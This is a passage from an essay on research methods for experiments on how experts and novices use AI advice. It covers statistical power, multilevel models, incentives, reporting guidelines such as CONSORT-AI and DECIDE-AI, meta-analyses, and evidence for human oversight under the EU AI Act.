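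The same arithmetic applies to claims that an interface narrows the gap between experts and novices. In *AI Knows Best?*, the gap in over-reliance between tutors and Prolific workers was statistically significant when the AI gave only suggestions, but not when it also gave its reasoning as text. To show that the reasoning narrowed the gap, the researchers would need a much larger sample than they would to detect the gap in either condition.

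### Getting more from a small number of experts

Each participant can judge more cases. This makes individual scores less dependent on luck, although it doesn't remove real differences in skill between people. Suppose that true accuracy varies among participants with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a variance of 64, and that chance adds a variance of about 2,000 to each right-or-wrong answer. To detect a 10-point difference between the experts' and the novices' gains, a study needs:

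| Cases per person | Variance of a person's score | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 264 | 331 |
| 50 | 104 | 130 |
| 200 | 74 | 93 |

Most of the benefit of giving each participant more cases comes from the early ones, and 200 cases would tire participants. Tsuchiya and Baba gave each participant 50 prediction tasks, which is reasonable when cases are short.

Participants can also judge some cases with AI and others without it, as the 140 radiologists did in the study by Yu and colleagues. Each person is then compared with themselves, so differences in skill cancel out. If individual gains vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, 50 cases per person would reduce the required sample from 130 to about 58. Researchers should vary the order of the two conditions, because what people learn from the AI may affect how they judge later cases without it. To test whether unassisted skill predicts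 gain, they have to measure the two on separate cases.

A study with many answers per person needs an analysis that recognises which answers came from the same person. If 60 people each judge 50 cases, the data have 3,000 rows but still come from only 60 people. In the example above, an analysis that treated the rows as independent would make the standard error of an effect between groups of people about 1.6 times too small. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating variation between people and between cases along with the effects of interest. A typical model for whether an answer is correct is

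log-odds = a + b·AI + c·expert + d·AI·expert + person + person's response to AI + case

AI and expert are each coded 1 or 0. The coefficient b is the effect of AI on novices, and d is how much that effect differs for experts. The model includes a term for each person's response to AI because experts differ from one another in how much AI helps them. Without it, the estimate of d would look more precise than it is. The term for cases accounts for some X-rays being harder than others, which matters if the researchers want to generalise beyond the X-rays they chose.

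Whether AI's effect differs between novices and experts can depend on the scale of the model. Suppose that AI raises novices' accuracy from 60% to 70% and experts' from 90% to 93.3%. The novices gain three times as many percentage points, but the odds of a correct answer rise by the same factor, about 1.56, in both groups, so d is zero on the log-odds scale. For an employer who cares about the number of mistakes, percentage points are the relevant scale, and researchers can calculate them from the fitted model.

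Several teams can also pool their data. Ten hospitals that each recruit about 40 experts and 40 novices would together have enough people to detect a difference of 0.4. Each hospital should test both groups in the same way. If some tested only experts and others only novices, differences between the hospitals would be mixed up with differences in expertise. The pooled results for cancer imaging in the review by Zhao and colleagues have this weakness.

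Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, prevents them from searching for a difference until they find one, though it doesn't make estimates more precise. A team with five measures of expertise and four outcomes could run 20 tests. If expertise made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. The team should commit to one main contrast, such as the experts' gain in accuracy minus the novices' gain. If it also predicts the direction of the difference and tests only for that, the required sample falls from 784 to about 618, but the team then can't claim a discovery if the difference is in the opposite direction.

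### A well-defined decision problem

Researchers need to know what a good decision would have been before they can say that novices over-rely on AI or that experts are biased against it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that participants must have enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. This means knowing the possible outcomes and actions, how each choice will be scored, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcome.

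They use an invented experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed, with these payoffs:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If the probability of a delay is q, booking earns 0.5 − 1.5q on average and not booking earns −0.5 + 1.3q. Booking is better only when q is below 1/2.8, or about 36%. At a probability of 40%, a rational person doesn't book the flight even though it will probably be on time. A researcher who counted correct predictions would mark that person wrong most of the time.

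Participants also need to know how common delays are. Suppose an AI system warns of 80% of the flights that will be late and wrongly warns of 20% of those that will be on time. If 5% of flights are late, a warning raises the probability of a delay to only 17%, so people should book anyway. If half of the flights are late, a warning raises the probability to 80%, so people should not book. Someone who knows only that the system is 80% accurate can't tell which choice is right.

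Experts can do badly in an experiment because they know how often an outcome occurs in practice. An airline employee may know that about 5% of flights on a route are late and sensibly ignore an AI's warning of a delay. If the researchers oversampled late flights to get enough of them, they would record this as under-reliance. A radiologist who knows how rare a disease is in ordinary practice could do badly for the same reason in an experiment where half of the images show it.

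Hullman and colleagues checked 46 of the studies from Lai and colleagues' survey. Their definition applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of these gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Four described their instructions too vaguely to tell, and the other 25 gave too little information. Even when studies gave enough information, it was sometimes inaccurate, most often because researchers told participants the model's accuracy on other data and then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

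Hullman and colleagues argue that even domain experts need to be told the base rates and payoffs, because otherwise the experiment also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researcher's choice of cases. Participants who hold reasonable but different beliefs will score badly, and nobody can distinguish this from poor use of the advice. However, doctors at work don't receive a summary of base rates and payoffs, so supplying one may remove some of the advantage that experts have in practice.

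The requirement also applies only to claims about the quality of people's decisions. If researchers assign AI at random and accuracy rises by 12 points among novices and 2 among experts, they can report both effects even if the problem was poorly defined, but in that case they can't conclude that the experts gained less because of a bias against AI.

### Experts' private knowledge

Giving all participants the same facts doesn't determine the best possible decision, because experts may have information the researchers never recorded, as the physicians did in the study by Alur and colleagues. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of the recorded information. The ideal decision-maker's score is an upper limit on people's performance only if the record contains everything relevant that they know.

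The researchers solve this by adding people's own decisions to the information available to the ideal decision-maker. Suppose that perfect use of the recorded data gives 80% accuracy, and that adding doctors' unaided decisions raises this to 84%. The doctors must know something that is missing from the data, so 84% is the fairer benchmark for them. If lay people's decisions add nothing, their benchmark stays at 80%. Doctors who score 78% are then 6 points below their benchmark, and lay people who score 70% are 10 points below theirs. A shared benchmark of 80% would put the doctors only 2 points short. Even 84% may be too low, because a yes-or-no decision captures only part of what a doctor knows.

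Hullman and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which researchers ask for a participant's own prediction before showing the AI's, and then treat the task as a choice between the two. This suits the judge-advisor experiments, which already collect a first answer.

Researchers can also compare strata by measuring how much useful information their decisions contain. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured this for people and an AI system on the same task. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%. Calculating these figures separately for experts and novices would show whether experts contribute new information or mostly repeat what the AI already provides.

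Hullman and colleagues also advise researchers to simulate ideal participants before recruiting real ones. This is especially useful when expertise varies. If an ideal expert would gain only two points from the AI's advice, researchers who expect a gain of ten have chosen the wrong cases or the wrong AI system for that group, and a larger sample won't help.

### Incentives for professionals and online workers

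The same payment can motivate people differently. Ten cents for each correct answer adds up to $3 over 30 cases, which may be most of an online worker's pay for the study but means little to a doctor. Scaling the bonus to usual earnings makes it equal relative to income, but then the groups work for different amounts of money. Neither method makes the groups' motivation the same, since doctors may care more about professional pride or helping research.

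Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies with online workers and found that 47 mentioned both a base payment and a bonus. They excluded studies that used only an organisation's own staff or students, so the review offers little guidance on paying professionals. It recommends choosing incentives to fit the goals of the study.

A bonus also gives experts less reason than novices to look at the advice. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and each correct answer earns 10 cents. Over 30 cases, a novice who is right in 60% can earn 60 cents more by copying the AI. An expert who is right in 90% would lose 30 cents that way, and can gain from the advice only by working out when the AI is more likely to be right. An expert who ignores the advice may therefore have sensibly decided that it isn't worth the effort.

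Professionals also have their own views about which mistakes matter. Suppose a doctor considers a missed tumour ten times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor should report a tumour whenever its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%, while an online worker who earns a bonus for each correct answer should do so only above 50%. If both see the same AI advice and conclude that the probability is 30%, the doctor will report a tumour and the worker won't. A researcher who measures only accuracy would count the doctor's answer as wrong in 70% of such cases, and could mistake a difference in values for over-reliance.

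To prevent this, researchers can tell all participants how heavily each kind of mistake counts, and use the same weights for payment and analysis. Of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues assessed, only seven clearly used the same scoring rule for both, and 14 paid participants the same amount however good their decisions were.

Researchers can instead ask for probabilities and pay by a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there is a tumour and 0 if there isn't. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 10%. The researchers can then apply the same threshold, either the doctor's or the worker's, to everyone's answers and see whether the groups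 still differ. This doesn't equalise effort, though. To find out how much effort matters, researchers would have to randomly assign different bonuses within each stratum, which again increases the number of experts they need.

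## What a study should report about its participants

Few teams can recruit enough experts to compare several levels of expertise, but every team can describe the people it did recruit. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Readers apply a study's results to people who did not take part in it.
2. They can do this only if they know how those people differ from the participants.
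3. Labels such as "domain expert" do not give them that information.
4. Researchers should therefore describe what their participants knew and could do, in enough detail for readers to make the comparison.

Readers usually want to apply a study's results to people who weren't in it. For example, a hospital manager who reads a study of 40 radiologists in another country wants to know what would happen with the hospital's own radiologists. The main exception is a reader who only wants to know whether an effect can occur at all.

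Studies should report participants' expertise even when it doesn't affect the results, because researchers often can't tell beforehand which differences between people will matter. Yu and colleagues found that years of experience did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI, and they could find this only because those years had been recorded. If AI advice affected everyone equally, researchers would likewise need well-described studies to find out.

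Labels are a poor substitute for a description because researchers use them so differently, often without stating a criterion, as Díaz and Smith found.

### One result, two descriptions

Suppose a team reports that AI advice raised the accuracy of 40 "medical experts" on chest X-rays by 8 percentage points, and that the AI system alone was right in 85% of cases. A hospital whose radiologists are right in 88% of cases is deciding whether to buy the system. Two very different samples fit the label:

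| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Doctors in their first year of specialist training | Radiologists with about 12 years of experience |
| Accuracy without AI | 65% | 88% |
| Accuracy with AI | 73% | 96% |
| Sensible decision for the hospital | Don't buy | Buy, or at least run a trial |

If the participants were trainees who switched to the AI's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, an 8-point gain means that they switched in about 40% of disagreements, since 8 / (85 − 65) = 0.4. If the hospital's radiologists switched at the same rate, they would lose 0.4 × (88 − 85) = 1.2 points. If the participants were experienced radiologists, they became more accurate than the AI, so they must have recognised much of its wrong advice. The hospital's radiologists could probably do the same.

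### What to report

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and verification | Where participants came from, how many people the researchers invited and excluded, and how they checked claims about jobs or qualifications |
| Training and role | Qualifications, specialty and current job, including whether participants make this kind of decision at work |
| Experience with the task | The number of similar cases they have handled, as well as their years in the job |
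| Unassisted accuracy | Their score without AI, and the number of cases behind it |
| AI knowledge | A test score or self-rating, with the exact questions |
| Practice with the tool | How long and how often they had used this system before |
| Training in the study | Instructions, practice cases, feedback and anything participants learned about the AI's accuracy |
| Spread within groups | A standard deviation, or the range that covers the middle half of the group, for each measure |
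| Results by level | The effect of AI at each level of expertise and the difference between levels, with margins of error |

The nine-cell grid can help researchers decide which kinds of knowledge to describe in most detail.

Unassisted accuracy is probably the most useful item. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that shows why. The researchers drew participants from the same pool for each task, kept the interface the same and used an AI system that was right in 73% of cases:

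| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People using AI did worse than the AI alone on the reviews but much better on the birds. A label such as "online workers" would be the same in both rows. The participants' unassisted accuracy differs by 26 points, which could plausibly explain the contrast, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

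An average can hide differences within a group. In the earlier example of an AI that is right in 80% of cases, novices gained 10 points and experts lost 5. A group with equal numbers of each would gain 2.5 points on average, as would a group in which everyone is right 75% of the time.

A study should report participants' knowledge of AI separately from their practice with the tool, because someone can know a lot about AI and never have seen the software being tested. It should also describe any training the researchers provided, because an employer can copy a half-hour practice session even though it can't give its staff ten more years of experience.

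*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes its participants fairly fully. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. Applicants had to report a salary above $40,000 and at least a year of experience in their field, rate their own skills highly, and pass a screening survey. These requirements excluded about 90% of them. More than 79% of participants had at least three years of experience, and nearly 47% had five or more. Participants rated their familiarity with AI tools at 3.62 out of 5 on average, and all completed a practice attempt before the main tasks. The group without AI provides a measure of unassisted performance. Its work earned an average grade of 3.32 out of 7, compared with 3.91 for people with AI.

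Participants also rated their professional ability at 4.13 out of 5, but this is weak evidence of their ability because only people with high self-ratings could take part, and applicants who wanted the work had a reason to rate themselves generously. Readers can discount the rating for these reasons only because Merali reports the entry rules.

### A poor and a good participant paragraph

These two paragraphs describe the same invented experiment. The poor one could appear in many published articles:

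> Of the 48 participants (27 women, mean age 33), 24 were domain experts and 24 were novices. All were familiar with AI. AI advice raised accuracy by 5 percentage points.

The good one takes about 200 words more:

> The researchers invited all 61 radiologists at three hospitals and checked the names of the 24 who took part against the national medical register. The comparison group was 24 fifth-year medical students, out of 130 invited at one university, which confirmed their enrolment. The radiologists had a median of 9 years in the specialty (middle half: 4 to 17) and read a median of 40 chest X-rays a week (15 to 70). The students had each completed a four-week radiology placement but had never reported on a patient's X-ray. On 30 images without AI, the radiologists were right in 86% of cases on average (standard deviation 8 points) and the students in 64% (11 points). On six questions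 about how image classifiers fail, printed in the appendix, the radiologists averaged 2.1 correct answers and the students 2.6. Seven radiologists and no students had used the software before. Everyone watched a five-minute video, which gave the AI's accuracy as 85%, and practised on ten images with feedback. On 30 other images with AI, the radiologists' accuracy rose by 1 point (95% confidence interval −3 to 5) and the students' by 9 points (4 to 14). The difference between these gains was 8 points (2 to 14).

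A hospital that read only the poor paragraph might expect its radiologists to gain 5 points. After reading the good paragraph, it would expect them to gain about 1 point, or none. It would also know that fewer than half of the invited radiologists took part, and that the volunteers may have been unusually interested in AI.

The good paragraph includes the number of images, so readers can work out how much of the spread in scores is due to chance. If every radiologist had a true accuracy of 86%, scores on 30 images would still vary with a standard deviation of √(0.86 × 0.14 / 30), or about 6.3 points. The observed standard deviation is 8 points, so the radiologists' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about √(8² − 6.3²) = 5 points.

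### What existing guidelines require

Medical researchers have developed reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what an article should contain. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items on AI to CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials. The extended version is CONSORT-AI. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, introduced DECIDE-AI, for small studies in which an AI system first influences the care of real patients. The two checklists treat users differently:

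| Information about users | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who the intended users are | 2a(i) | 2b |
| How researchers recruited the users, and whom they excluded | No AI-specific item | 3b |
| What expertise the system requires | 5(iv) for handling the input data; notes to 5(vi) for understanding the output | No separate item |
| What the users in the study were like | No AI-specific item | 9b |
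| How users learned to work with the system | Notes to 5(iv) and 5(vi) | 3c |
| How much they used it | No AI-specific item | 10a |
| How their performance changed with practice | No AI-specific item | 14b |

The most important distinction is between the expertise a system requires and the expertise its users had. Item 5(iv) of CONSORT-AI concerns "what level of expertise was required of users". Researchers could satisfy it by writing that the software is for qualified radiologists, without mentioning that most of the radiologists in the trial had qualified that year. Item 9b of DECIDE-AI addresses this omission by requiring the "baseline characteristics of the users included in the study".

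The difference partly reflects who counts as a participant. In a medical trial, the participants are usually the patients, and doctors are part of the treatment. Vasey and colleagues report that the experts who developed DECIDE-AI debated this at length and decided to count users as participants too, because users' characteristics, such as experience, can change how well a system works.

DECIDE-AI is therefore the better model for experiments on AI advice, even outside medicine, but it isn't enough. Item 9b doesn't specify which characteristics to report, so a table of ages and job titles might appear to satisfy it. DECIDE-AI also makes a comparison with unassisted clinicians optional, and no item specifically covers users' knowledge of AI.

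A third medical guideline, STARD-AI, appeared in 2025. It was planned for studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose disease, as described in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*. Such studies can measure accuracy without observing anyone use the AI's advice, so STARD-AI is less relevant to experiments on reliance.

Kaur and colleagues offer a template for documenting how much online workers earned in an experiment and why the researchers chose that amount. Nine of the 97 papers they reviewed reported neither a base payment nor a bonus. The template covers motivation, so researchers would still need to add the items on expertise.

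### Whether researchers follow the guidelines

In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 trials against CONSORT-AI. They reported 97% compliance with item 5(iv), which covers users' expertise. However, they counted "not applicable" as compliance, and the item applies only where people handle the system's input data, so the share of trials that described their users' expertise may be lower than 97%.

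Only ten of the 65 trials reported using CONSORT-AI. Those ten met a median of 96% of all its items, compared with 84% for the 41 trials that mentioned no guideline. Careful researchers may be more likely to use a checklist, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. Of the 52 journals that published these trials, only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) found much worse adherence to the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline in 19 studies of AI systems for glaucoma, an eye disease. On average the studies met 85% of the general items but only 30% of the AI-specific ones. None reported how users became familiar with the system (item 3c), how much they used it (10a) or how their performance changed with practice (14b).

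These results are a weak test of the guideline, because many of the studies were published before it and none cited it. Judging by their titles, several compared algorithms rather than observing clinicians, so they may have had few users to describe. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues treated patients' informed consent as a sign that a study was an early clinical evaluation, and that criterion could easily include algorithm comparisons.

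### What missing reports cost a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis could show how expertise changes the effect of AI even if each study tested only one group, but only if the studies describe their participants in comparable ways.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23, with both figures adjusted for small samples. When an article lacked the numbers needed, they asked its authors for them and excluded the experiment if they got no answer.

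They coded participants in only two ways: as crowdworkers or not, and as experts or not. The expert label made almost no difference, whereas whether people or the AI did better alone made a very large one:

| Group of results | People with AI compared with people alone | People with AI compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.67 | −0.23 |
| Non-experts | +0.63 | −0.23 |
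| People better than the AI | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | +0.74 | −0.54 |

The published table appears to have an error in the rows for experts and non-experts, where the p-values don't match the confidence intervals. The counts also look odd. The table lists 235 results from experts and 164 from crowdworkers, but only 370 in total, so at least 29 results would have to come from crowdworkers who counted as experts. The labels or counts may have been swapped. A swap would not affect the comparison between experts and non-experts, since both estimates are −0.23.

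The evidence is too weak to justify giving less attention to the type of participant, one of several factors that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest researchers may wish to focus on less. Based on the published intervals, the difference between experts and non-experts has a margin of error of roughly ±0.33, so a difference larger than the overall loss of 0.23 could have gone undetected. A yes-or-no label also groups a senior radiologist with anyone else a research team called an expert.

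Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported how well people did without the AI, so that they could compare that performance with the AI's. They had no comparable figures for experience with the task, AI knowledge or practice with the tool. Their analysis therefore can't show whether these factors matter once unassisted accuracy is known, but it does suggest that a measured score is more informative than a label such as "expert".

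Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a version that AI agents update automatically. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (by 0.35).

Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants (p < 0.001), whereas in the 2024 analysis the two groups had gained almost equally. The label "crowdworker" doesn't explain the change. Crowdworkers may have less relevant knowledge or less reason to make an effort, or researchers may give them different tasks. The comparison is also exploratory and does not correct for the number of factors tested.

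Missing information still limits the larger analysis. The researchers left a result out of the comparison when the paper did not make its category clear. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. For the other 91%, the data don't show whether the people or the AI were better at the task, although this was the strongest predictor of how much people gained.

### Evidence about human oversight

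Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. After an amendment in 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as judging whether someone qualifies for a loan, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

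Neither article sets a level of competence or requires an experiment. But a supplier that wants to show that oversight works will need evidence, and the value of that evidence depends on whom the researchers tested. Suppose a supplier cites an experiment in which overseers rejected 70% of a credit model's wrong recommendations. If the overseers were loan officers who had trained with the model for two days, the result is weak evidence of how new employees would perform at a bank that trains them with a one-hour video. If the researchers described the training, the bank could provide it too and have better reason to expect similar results.

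A job title would be weak evidence of competence in this sense. Gaube and colleagues tested radiologists, who had the right profession for the task but judged only about half of the cases correctly when the advice was wrong. Regulators would learn more from how often overseers with a given level of training catch the system's mistakes.

Vasey and colleagues note that early clinical studies can inform regulatory decisions, for example through the intended use that researchers state. They define intended use to include the user population. A study of specialists would therefore be incomplete evidence for a system also marketed to general practitioners.

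### Objections to fuller reporting

Detailed descriptions can identify people in small professions. If researchers divide 24 radiologists by three hospitals, two sexes and four bands of experience, the table has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 cells, with an average of one person each. If the table also includes accuracy, colleagues could find out who did badly. This is a serious objection to publishing a row of data for each person, but a much weaker one to publishing summaries. Researchers can report each characteristic separately, leave out the names of hospitals, and give the interquartile range instead of the extremes. They can also use a fitted slope to describe how accuracy changes with experience, without showing individual points. These summaries lose some detail, but that is acceptable in a very small specialty.

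Fuller reporting also takes time and space. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. Some of the experts who worked on DECIDE-AI feared that it covered too much for one article. Vasey and colleagues answer that researchers needn't evaluate everything on the list. If they did not study how users' performance changed, they can say so and explain why. They can also put details in a supplement.

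Researchers can collect most of the items on participants with a few questions, but measuring unassisted accuracy can take much more work. Experiments that collect a first answer before showing the advice already measure it, while others need extra cases or a group without AI. If researchers can report only three items, the best choices are probably how they recruited and verified participants, how many similar cases participants had handled, and how accurate participants were without AI. These three would have been enough to tell sample A from sample B.

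Self-reports are often unreliable, as shown by the near-zero correlation between how well people said they understood an AI system and how well they did when tested on it. Test scores and verified facts are therefore preferable. A study that reports self-ratings should label them as such and print the exact question, so that readers can discount the answers. Writing "all participants were familiar with AI" is worse because it presents an unreliable answer as a fact.

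When researchers record more about participants, they can compare results in more ways and are more likely to find a difference by chance. The risk comes from the added statistical tests, not from describing the sample, so researchers should preregister one main comparison by expertise level and present the others as exploratory.

Reporting fewer comparisons would not solve the problem if researchers chose which ones to report by their results. If 100 teams compare experts with novices and no real difference exists, about five will find a significant difference by chance. If only those five publish the comparison, a meta-analysis will wrongly find a difference. The chance differences will largely cancel out if all 100 teams publish their estimates.
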